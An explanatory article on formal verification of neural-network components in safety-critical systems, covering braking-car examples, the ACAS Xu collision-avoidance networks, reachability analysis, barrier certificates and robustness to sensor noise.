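# Safety specifications, sensor noise and attacks: three properties that formal methods certify in learning-enabled systems

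## Learning-enabled systems and what a formal proof about one says

A learning-enabled system is a physical or software system in which at least one component learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. The component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function whose many numerical settings, called weights, are determined by training. Cars that brake by themselves, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and factory robots can all contain such networks, and a wrong output in any of them can injure people. Formal methods, a branch of computer science, use mathematical proof to establish what a program or machine can and cannot do. Researchers who apply these methods to learning-enabled systems try to prove that the system meets a stated safety requirement, that sensor errors do not disrupt it, and that an attacker cannot make it fail.

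### Where the network sits

The US National Science Foundation's funding call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) uses the term "learning-enabled system" for any system with embedded machine-learning components. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, uses a narrower definition, in which the component also updates its knowledge while it operates. This updating matters because a proof about a network holds only for one fixed set of weights. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues warn in *ScenicProver* (2025) that even fine-tuning a network can invalidate all earlier analysis.

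The main example is a simplified automatic emergency braking system, which has the usual arrangement. Sensors turn the scene ahead into numbers, and a perception component uses those numbers to estimate the distance to the car in front. A controller turns the estimate into a throttle or brake command, and the plant (the control engineer's word for the machine being controlled, here the vehicle) speeds up or slows down. The system's surroundings include the road, the weather and other drivers. Because braking changes the distance that the sensors measure next, the system and its surroundings form a closed loop.

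A neural network can handle perception, control or both, and its role determines how fully engineers can specify its correct behaviour. A controller network takes in quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can list commands that would be wrong in a given situation. This is harder for a perception network, which takes in pixels, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a pedestrian. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, concludes that a proof of full correctness is unrealistic for tasks such as recognising images. Engineers can still prove particular properties that a correct network ought to have.

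### A system, an environment and a property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes three inputs and checks whether the first satisfies the third in the second: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. For an emergency braking system, S describes the sensors, the network, the controller and the brakes. E describes the road and how other vehicles may move, and Φ might be that the car always keeps a minimum distance from any object. Seshia and colleagues observe that this Φ does not refer to any learned component, which avoids the difficulty of defining a pedestrian in pixels.

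E deserves as much scrutiny as S. Verification engineers usually let E include more behaviour than can really occur, because a proof that covers too many cases also covers the real ones. But in city traffic, an E that is too broad can make a safety property impossible to prove. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by others on a busy road. If the other cars may do anything at all, no action by the surrounded car can rule out a crash, so "never has an accident" is false for every possible controller. A provable property needs an E that limits what other drivers do, and the proof applies to real traffic only to the extent that real drivers stay within those limits.

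The scope of S also varies. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) distinguishes proofs about the network alone from proofs about the closed loop. When the proof is about the network alone, the specification constrains the network's outputs. In a closed-loop proof, it constrains the states of the plant, and the proof must also model the plant's physics, usually as differential equations.

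A formal proof does not always require analysing the network, however. The braking system of Vin and colleagues has a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned perception component, and uses the median of their three distance estimates. The radar's manufacturer guarantees a maximum error if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees one if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within the permitted error, and the median cannot fall outside the range between them. The distance estimate is therefore accurate whatever the camera network outputs. In all other conditions the guarantees lapse, and Vin and colleagues use simulation, which gives only a probability that the estimate is good.

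### Networks, distances and the common template

Most verification work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU replaces a negative number by zero and leaves any other number alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU network passes its input x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies the ReLU to every entry:

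z_i = ReLU(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), with z_0 = x

The last layer often omits the ReLU. The whole network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors, and its graph is made of flat pieces joined at creases.

A norm, written ‖v‖, measures the size of a vector v. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length. For v = (0.3, −0.4), these norms are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, respectively.

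The ball of radius ε (epsilon) around a point x₀ is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. It is round under the ℓ2 norm and a box under the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each entry of x₀ change by up to ε independently of the others.

With these pieces, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem for a network in one line:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

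X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a robot's controller must never choose "right" when there is an obstacle on the robot's right. X is then the set of states with an obstacle on the right, and Y is the set of all outputs except "right".

Local robustness fits the same template. Take a network that classifies images by giving each possible label a score and choosing the label with the highest. Let x₀ be one image and k its label. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

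for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, f_k(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j

Here X is a ball and Y is the set of score vectors in which label k wins. The formula contains nothing about what the image shows or what the label is for. It requires only that the label stay the same throughout the ball, so a network that misclassifies x₀ is still robust if it gives the same wrong label everywhere in the ball.

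### Proof, counterexample or no answer

A verifier is a program that takes such a problem and returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The small network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) illustrates all three. Let X be the numbers from −1 to 1. The property "f(x) is at most 3" holds, and the proof is that f never decreases as x grows, so its largest value is f(1) = 3. The property "f(x) is at most 2" fails, and running the network once at x = 1 confirms the counterexample. To save time, many verifiers compute a range that is wider than the true one. If a verifier computed only that f(x) lies between 0 and 3.5, it could not prove or disprove the first property and should return no answer.

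A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. Liu and colleagues call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful, because its proofs can be trusted and an "unknown" result only wastes time. An unsound verifier is dangerous because it can report a false property as proved.

The annual competition for these tools penalises wrong results heavily. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong result lost 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that breaks the property.

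Even this check is imprecise, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while a computer runs the network with rounded ones, and the two can disagree close to the boundary of a property. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample had to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers recomputed the network's output in one fixed software set-up. If that output missed the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not count the result as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. A proof about the ideal network therefore does not fully cover the network as a deployed system's chip computes it, and someone has to account for the small difference separately.

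### Why testing does not give the same assurance

Each test checks the system at one point of X. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a box that lets every pixel vary by 0.1 has 2^784 corners, or about 10^236, so it is impossible to test even the corners. A proof covers every point in the box.

Tests can still support a statistical claim, but when failures are rare, the tests must be very long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, consider an accident that happens with probability p in each hour of driving. They prove that a test of 1/p hours will have no such accident with probability at least e^(−2), about 14 percent; for small p the true figure is nearer 37 percent. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours. A car as dangerous as a human driver therefore has a better than one in three chance of finishing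 a million test hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour, without a fatal accident, just as a car that never kills anyone would. For a car a thousand times safer, the corresponding test is 30 billion miles long, and it must start over if the planning software changes.

Testing is still necessary. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, but that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on the meaning of an input. A road test also exercises the actual car on an actual road, whereas a proof covers only the models S and E. If either model is wrong, the car can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

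### The three properties

*Meeting a safety specification.* From every permitted starting state, and for every behaviour of the surroundings that E allows, the system never reaches a bad state. If s_t is the state at time t, Init the set of starting states and Bad the set of states to avoid, the property is

for every s_0 in Init, every behaviour in E and every time t, s_t is not in Bad

The situation supplies the input, and the application defines what is bad: a collision, say, or a speed above the limit.

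*Tolerating sensor noise.* The true value is x, but the sensor delivers x + n, where n is a measurement error that nobody chose. Write Y(x) for the outputs that are acceptable when the true value is x. If δ is a known bound on the error, the property is

for every n with ‖n‖ ≤ δ, f(x + n) lies in Y(x)

If a probability distribution describes the error instead, f(x + n) must lie in Y(x), the set of acceptable outputs for the true value x, with probability at least 1 − η, for some small η.

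*Resisting attack.* An adversary replaces x by another input x′, taken from the set A(x) of inputs that the adversary is able to produce. A threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, fixes both A(x) and the set G of outputs that serve the attacker's purpose. The property is

for every x′ in A(x), f(x′) is not in G

The three formulas have much the same form. They differ in what determines the input (the situation, the physics of the sensor, or an opponent) and in what counts as a bad output. Research programmes sometimes divide along the same lines. For example, NSF included robustness and reliability under uncertainty in the kinds of safety research it would fund, but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

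### A braking car

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Every 0.1 seconds its controller reads the measured distance, and if the reading is at or below a threshold T, it brakes at 8 m/s² until the car stops. The property Φ is that the car never touches the obstacle. In this example, we assume that the sensors are perfect, the brakes act at once, and the car starts well beyond the threshold. The braking figure is realistic but slightly cautious for a dry road. *Decelerations for Vehicles with Anti-lock Brake Systems (ABS)* (Miller, King and colleagues, 2023) reports measured average decelerations of about 0.87 to 1.08 g, or 8.5 to 10.6 m/s², on dry asphalt and concrete.

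A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is 400/16 = 25 m. A threshold of 25 m is still too short. In one counterexample, a reading is 26 m, so the controller does not brake. The car covers 2 m before the next reading, begins braking at 24 m, and reaches the obstacle at √(400 − 2 · 8 · 24) = 4 m/s.

Every threshold T below 27 m fails in the same way, because a reading can fall between T and 27 m, and braking then begins with less than 25 m left. With T = 27 m the property holds, because the last reading before braking was above 27 m and the car has moved 2 m since, so more than 25 m remain when the brakes engage. This argument covers all of the infinitely many starting distances beyond the threshold.

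The 27 m threshold is the 25 m needed to stop plus the 2 m travelled between decisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, also allows for the time before a vehicle responds, but it makes the harsher assumption that the vehicle may accelerate as hard as it can during that time. A car that could do so between two readings would need a threshold above 27 m.

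## Satisfying a safety specification: the case of aircraft collision avoidance

The braking car's controller compares one reading with one threshold, so a few lines of algebra show whether the car is safe. A neural network controller replaces the threshold with thousands of learned weights, too many to check by hand. Researchers have studied proofs about such controllers largely on one example, ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft. Some specifications for ACAS Xu constrain a single output of the network, while others require that the two aircraft never come too close.

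### The 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace the collision-avoidance equipment now mandatory on large commercial aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability and each outcome has a reward or penalty. They used this model to compute a score for every advisory at each point on a grid of situations. The resulting table is too large for onboard memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that it exceeds 2 GB even after a reduction by a factor of about 180, while the latest versions of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, analysed an early prototype that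 replaces it with 45 networks needing less than 3 MB in total.

In the vocabulary of these systems, the aircraft that receives the advice is the ownship and the other one is the intruder. Seven quantities describe an encounter, and two of them only select which network to use: the previous advisory, with five possibilities, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The selected network takes the remaining five as inputs:

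- ρ, the distance between the aircraft in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading
- v_own, the ownship's speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second

Both angles are measured counterclockwise in radians and lie between −π and π. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and outputs five scores, one per advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

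Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that such inputs bypass the problem of perception entirely, so an engineer can write "the intruder is near and on the left" as a few inequalities.

### Ten properties of a single decision

Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties. Each has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which limits the scores. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, call such a pair a contract for the network. Four of the ten are:

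| Property | Precondition | Postcondition | Result of Katz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (distant, much slower intruder) | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | Proved on 41 networks, undecided on 4 |
| 3 (intruder straight ahead and approaching) | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | Proved on all 42 networks tested |
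| 5 (near intruder approaching from the left) | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | "Strong right" has the lowest score | Proved on the one network tested |
| 8 (large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left") | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1200 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score | Refuted on the one network tested |

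There were 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the purpose, proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on the other 5. One of those 5 was property 7, which covers the entire input range of one network and forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

Property 2 accounts for 35 of the 36 counterexamples. It has the same precondition as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score, which would make it the worst choice. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they can advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues concluded that this behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The counterexample to property 8, however, exposed an input on which the network's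 output did not match the table, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers to save time, so any of these results could be unsound. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

They also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary inputs and with radii from 0.01 to 0.1 under the ℓ∞ norm. At three of the inputs, the advisory stayed the same everywhere within a radius of 0.1. At the other two, it stayed the same within 0.025 but not within 0.05.

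The ten properties became a standard test for verifiers. The benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) has 186 combinations of property and network, and it was used again in 2026. Researchers also use the networks to test methods that give weaker guarantees. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a method that computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates a property.

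### Why correct decisions can still end in a collision

None of the ten properties is stated in terms of collisions. For ACAS Xu, the event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost their vertical separation. Property 5 applies to the network for τ = 0, when the vertical separation is already gone, and to distances between 250 and 400 feet. Every situation it covers is therefore already a near mid-air collision. The proof establishes that the network then advises a strong right turn, which is sensible but comes too late to avoid that event.

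Property 3 has a similar weakness. Its precondition puts the aircraft at most 1800 feet apart and closing at about 1940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 30 feet. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, they pass within 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises. All 42 networks satisfy the property, but with the τ = 0 networks, a near mid-air collision always follows.

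A stronger postcondition would not solve this, because whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. The system issues a new advisory every second and may reverse the last one, so a series of turns that each look reasonable could still lead the ownship into the intruder's path. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore describe the properties of Katz and colleagues as sanity checks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to a requirement on the system that contains the model.

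### A safety property of the closed loop

To make that connection, let s be the full state of an encounter: the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft, the time τ and the previous advisory. Every second the networks turn s into an advisory N(s), and the aircraft move to a new state s′ = F(s, N(s)). If the environment model lets the intruder manoeuvre, or the pilot respond inexactly, then several new states are possible. A state is reachable if some sequence of these steps leads to it from a permitted starting state. With Reach for the set of all reachable states and Bad for the set of near mid-air collisions, the requirement that the system never reach a bad state becomes

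Reach ∩ Bad = ∅

Forward reachability analysis tries to prove this by computing the reachable states one time step at a time:

1. Begin with R_0, the set of all permitted starting states.
2. Find every advisory that the networks can give somewhere in the current set R_t.
3. Move the aircraft forward by one second under each of those advisories. The resulting states form R_(t+1).
4. If R_(t+1) contains a bad state, stop without a proof. If R_(t+1) equals R_t, stop with a proof, because every later step would only produce the same safe set again. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

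The sets contain infinitely many states, so the analysis usually divides the state space into cells and includes a whole cell whenever any part of it might be reachable. This keeps the proof sound but can cause false alarms. For example, if the braking car has a threshold of 27 m and a cell runs from 26 to 28 m, the car brakes in only part of that cell. A verifier that treats the cell as a unit must allow for a car that fails to brake at 26 m, so it reports a possible collision that the real car cannot have. Splitting the cell at 27 m removes the false alarm. Finer cells generally allow more proofs but take more computing time.

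### Proofs for two simplified systems

Julian and Kochenderfer applied forward reachability to two open-source systems they modelled on early versions of ACAS X. They used an existing verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory a network could give within each cell, and assumed that any of them could occur anywhere in the cell.

VerticalCAS, a system of nine small networks, advises the ownship to climb or descend. The analysis assumes that the intruder flies level. Here a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The analysis begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and covers 653,600 cells. When they lose it, every reachable state has at least 390 feet of vertical separation. The reachable set stops changing 29 seconds later, with a minimum vertical separation of 530 feet, so the ownship is safe for all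 future time.

This first proof assumes that the pilot follows each climb or descent advisory with exactly the nominal acceleration. Julian and Kochenderfer then gradually relaxed this assumption. The proof held when the acceleration could differ from nominal by 5 feet per second squared in either direction, but failed at 6. The failure does not show that a collision can happen, because the cells overestimate which states are reachable.

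When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed pilots to respond up to three seconds late, they found many reachable near mid-air collisions. The system may advise a descent while the pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs past the intruder. The system may then reverse its advice, and the pilot can be late again. They restored the proof by adding a rule that prevents the system from reversing more than once. Checking a property of single advisories could not have revealed this fault, because each reversal is reasonable given where the aircraft are at that moment.

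HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories, as ACAS Xu does, but its proof covers much less. It assumes that the ownship flies at a fixed 200 feet per second and that the intruder flies straight at a fixed 185. The analysis took 227 hours of processor time for 74.1 million cells and proved a separation of at least 1046 feet. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slight variations in the turn rates, the proof failed. They then retrained the networks to issue alerts more readily. The new networks alerted more often but were provably safe for variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second.

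Two further attempts to prove HorizontalCAS safe failed. One allowed position errors of up to 5 percent of the distance to the intruder. In many cells the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not exclude endless reversals. The other attempt gave the two aircraft equal speeds. An intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the ownship can chase it into a collision, so no controller is safe against every such intruder. A proof therefore has to assume some limit on the intruder's behaviour, just as it must for the other cars in the surrounded-car example of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

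### Working backward from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, returned to the 45 original networks and tried to cover their full range of speeds, from 100 to 1200 feet per second for the ownship and from 0 to 1200 for the intruder. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship flies at constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A failure under these conditions therefore can't be blamed on sensor noise, a slow pilot or a hostile intruder.

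Their method, backward reachability, starts from the bad states and works backward to find the states that could have led to them. In the braking car example, the car hits the obstacle if it is still travelling at 20 m/s with 25 m or less to go. To get into that position, it must have been within 27 m at the previous reading and not braked. But a controller with a threshold of 27 m always brakes at such a reading, so no earlier state leads to a bad one, and the car is safe.

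For the aircraft, Bak and Tran first made the number of possible network inputs finite. They added a step that rounds the state of the encounter to the nearest point on a grid before it reaches the network. A computer can then find the network's advisory at each grid point simply by running it, however large or complicated the network is. In the first attempt, the grid spacing was 500 feet for positions, 100 feet per second for speeds and 1.5 degrees for headings. Bak and Tran divided the set of near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 pieces, each with an assumption about the last advisory before the collision. For every piece, the algorithm works as follows:

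1. Move both aircraft back by one second, assuming that the ownship was following the last advisory. Under these assumptions about flight, the calculation is exact.
2. Run the networks at every grid point that the resulting set touches, once for each of the five advisories that might have come earlier.
3. Keep only the states in which a network really issues the advisory assumed in step 1, and discard the rest.
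4. If any remaining state has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range, the algorithm has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. If no states remain, the piece is unreachable. Otherwise, repeat from step 1.

If the algorithm proves that every piece is unreachable, the system with rounding is safe. If it finds a path, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the replay has no collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process must end with either a safe rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

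### The collisions that Bak and Tran found

The search usually took less than a minute to find paths to a collision, and the replays confirmed that the original networks also fail. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range might prevent this. In another encounter, the ownship has already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1100 feet per second, and there would be no collision without the system. But the system orders a series of right turns that bring the ownship back into the path, and the distance falls to 254 feet.

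The intruders in these two encounters fly at roughly the speed of sound, an unusual threat to a slow drone. A third counterexample is harder to dismiss because the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second (about 430 km/h) and the ownship at 111. After more than two minutes, the direction to the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where the angle θ jumps from −π to π. The physical situation hardly changes, but the network's input for θ changes by its full range, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. Bak and Tran consider the jump in θ the likely cause.

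With a finer grid, they also proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds of 1000 to 1200 feet per second and every intruder speed in the design range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, they found another counterexample in the original networks, but it is marginal, with a final distance of 498.5 feet against the limit of 500.

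Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found a near mid-air collision in about one of every 88,000. In every one, the intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second, so the failure with the slow intruder never appeared. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, a batch of 1.5 million simulations, the size used in earlier evaluations of the networks, produced 0.07 collisions on average.

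Those evaluations, however, estimated how much the system reduces the overall risk of collision, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors, and nobody expected the risk to be zero. The counterexamples are compatible with a large reduction in average risk, but they refute the stronger claim that the system always keeps the aircraft apart. The encounter from behind shows that a system that reduces risk on average can still cause a particular collision.

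Each favourable assumption narrows the proof, which has to hold in every encounter. The counterexamples are less affected, because each needs only one realistic encounter, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed is realistic. The proof applies only if the aircraft uses the rounding step, since Bak and Tran warn that the original system may be unsafe even when the rounded one is safe. The proof also checks for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2400 feet per second can cross the whole 1000-foot collision zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

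Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the table they imitate, so their results do not show whether the fault lies in the networks or the table. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Net corrects only the errors a network makes in imitating the table. It runs a trained network together with a small table that stores the correct advisory for every grid point where the network is wrong, so the combination always agrees with the original table at those points and at every other grid point. On simplified horizontal and vertical systems, the networks got at least 97 percent of the entries right, and the combination was almost a thousand times smaller than the horizontal table and more than ten times smaller than the vertical one.

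In this approach, the table is the specification. A Safety Net satisfies it at every grid point, but if the table permits a collision, the Safety Net does too. Christensen and colleagues note that their check covers only the grid points, whereas an earlier version of the method verified agreement over the continuous regions between them. Both versions need a separate proof of closed-loop safety.

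### Proving an invariant instead

Reachability analysis follows the system through time. A safety certificate, or barrier function, makes this unnecessary. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and it must meet two conditions:

1. *Separation.* B(s) < 0 for every permitted starting state s, and B(s) ≥ 0 for every bad state s.
2. *Invariance.* If B(s) < 0, then B(s′) < 0 for every state s′ that can follow s.

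The first condition ensures that the system starts in the set of states where B is negative, and the second ensures that no step can take it out of that set. A set that a system cannot leave is called forward invariant. Since B is not negative in any bad state, the system never reaches one. Reasoning about a single step is therefore enough to prove safety over any number of steps.

For the braking car at speed v and distance d from the obstacle, a suitable function is the stopping distance minus the distance left:

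B(d, v) = v²/16 − d

At the start, v is 20 m/s and d is more than 27 m, so B is less than 25 − 27 = −2. At the obstacle, d is zero, so B cannot be negative, which establishes separation. Invariance has two cases. If the car does not brake, its last reading was above 27 m, so after 0.1 seconds d is still above 25 m and B is below zero. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the stopping distance and the remaining distance shrink at the same rate, so B does not change. Both conditions hold, so the car never hits the obstacle.

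With a threshold of 26 m, the second condition fails. A car at 26.5 m has B = −1.5 and does not brake, and at the next reading it has B = 0.5. In this example the car really is unsafe, but in general a failed condition shows only that this B is not a certificate, and another function might still be one.

Julian and Kochenderfer's final reachable set is also an invariant. It includes all the ways an intruder can enter the encounter, it contains no near mid-air collision, and another second of flight adds no new states. They had to compute it step by step over millions of cells, whereas someone who can guess a certificate only needs to check the two conditions. A certificate is easy to guess from the stopping distance for a car with one obstacle, and safe-distance rules for cars make use of this. Guessing one can be very hard for a system with many interacting quantities.

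One solution is to train a second neural network to serve as B. The proof holds however the network was trained, as long as the finished network meets the two conditions. If the motion of the system is simple enough to write into the same problem, the invariance condition also fits the common template for network verification. A verifier built for networks alone can then prove a property of the closed loop. The cersyve benchmark, used in the 2026 verification competition, is a current example of such a problem.

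The condition uses the certificate network twice, at s and at s′. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's older file format could not express properties that use the same network more than once, and that its replacement, released in 2026, was designed to remove such limits.

### Closed-loop results in 2025 and 2026

Closed-loop verification has its own annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results for systems that use neural networks as feedback controllers. In the 2025 edition, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The competition for verifying networks in isolation is larger, with 13 tools taking part in 2026.

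Spacecraft docking gives an idea of what is feasible. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a network that steers one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. Researchers at Stanford University helped to prove that the spacecraft never docks faster than a safe speed and that it eventually docks from any starting point within a bounded region. The second result is a liveness property (something good eventually happens), and it rules out a controller that stays safe by never approaching. The programme's researchers regard the work as state of the art but say such methods are limited to systems with few inputs and actions and fairly simple motion.

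General-purpose tools had more trouble with the same task. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that no tool could verify the competition's Spacecraft Docking benchmark in the latest results at the time. It also notes that the benchmarks are modest, with small networks and linear or relatively simple nonlinear equations of motion.

Most of these tools compute forward. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) attribute the neglect of backward analysis partly to its poor scalability and present new algorithms for systems with nonlinear motion. Bak and Tran could compute exact predecessors because their aircraft moved in straight lines or steady turns. When the motion is more complicated, an algorithm has to approximate them. To prove that a system avoids a collision, the approximation must include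 every state that could lead to one, though it may include others. If the goal is instead to prove that the system reaches a target, such as a docking port, the approximation must include only states from which it is certain to get there. Akinwande and colleagues compute both kinds and combine them with forward analysis. Their new algorithms significantly outperform earlier ones on their benchmarks.

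## Sensitivity to sensor noise

Most closed-loop proofs about aircraft assume accurate readings. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for HorizontalCAS, for example, failed once they allowed errors in the intruder's position. Real sensors always have some error, so anyone proving a property of a deployed system has to describe those errors and show that the outputs stay acceptable despite them.

### A limit or a probability

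As before, x is the true value, n the measurement error and Y(x) the set of acceptable outputs. In the bounded form, each input i can have its own error limit δ_i, because the inputs have different units, such as metres for distance and degrees for heading:

for every x in X and every n with |n_i| ≤ δ_i for each i, f(x + n) lies in Y(x)

X is the set of situations in which the system operates. The probabilistic form permits a bad output with a small probability η:

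for every x in X, Pr(f(x + n) lies in Y(x)) ≥ 1 − η, where n is drawn from D

The braking car shows how the two forms differ. With perfect sensors, a threshold of 27 m keeps it safe. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 m, that threshold is no longer enough. At a true distance of 26.6 m the sensor may read 27.1 m, so the car does not brake, and by the next reading it has only 24.6 m left, less than the 25 m it needs to stop. A threshold of 27.5 m restores the proof, because a reading above 27.5 m means the true distance is above 27 m.

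Suppose instead that the error follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so no threshold guarantees that the car stops in time. The outcome depends on the one reading that the car takes between 27 and 25 m from the obstacle. With a threshold of 27.5 m, the car can fail to stop in time only if that reading is too long by more than 0.5 m, or 2.5 standard deviations. The probability of this is at most 0.62 percent, so the car satisfies the property for η = 0.01 but not for η = 0.001.

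Engineers take the limit or the distribution from the manufacturer's data sheet, or they calibrate the sensor against a more accurate instrument. Either way, the result is valid only under certain conditions. In the braking system of Vin and colleagues, for example, the guarantee on the laser's maximum error does not hold in rain. A data sheet may also give a standard deviation where the proof needs a maximum. If engineers set the limit at three standard deviations, a Gaussian error exceeds it in 0.27 percent of readings, or about once every 37 seconds at ten readings per second.

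If the sensor error can exceed the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies to the car. With a threshold of 27.5 m and a true error limit of 0.6 m, some starting distances lead to a collision. The probabilistic result is also sensitive to the assumed noise. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m, the bound on the collision probability rises from 0.62 percent to 4.8 percent.

### Measuring the response to an error

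Before choosing sensors, an engineer may want to know which input most affects a network's prediction. *Verification of the learned model* (Grese and Pasareanu) defines a network's sensitivity to an input feature as the smallest change in that feature that alters the prediction while all other features stay fixed, so a smaller value means a more sensitive feature. A verifier can find this value by testing candidates in turn. For each candidate, it either proves that no smaller change alters the prediction or returns a change that does.

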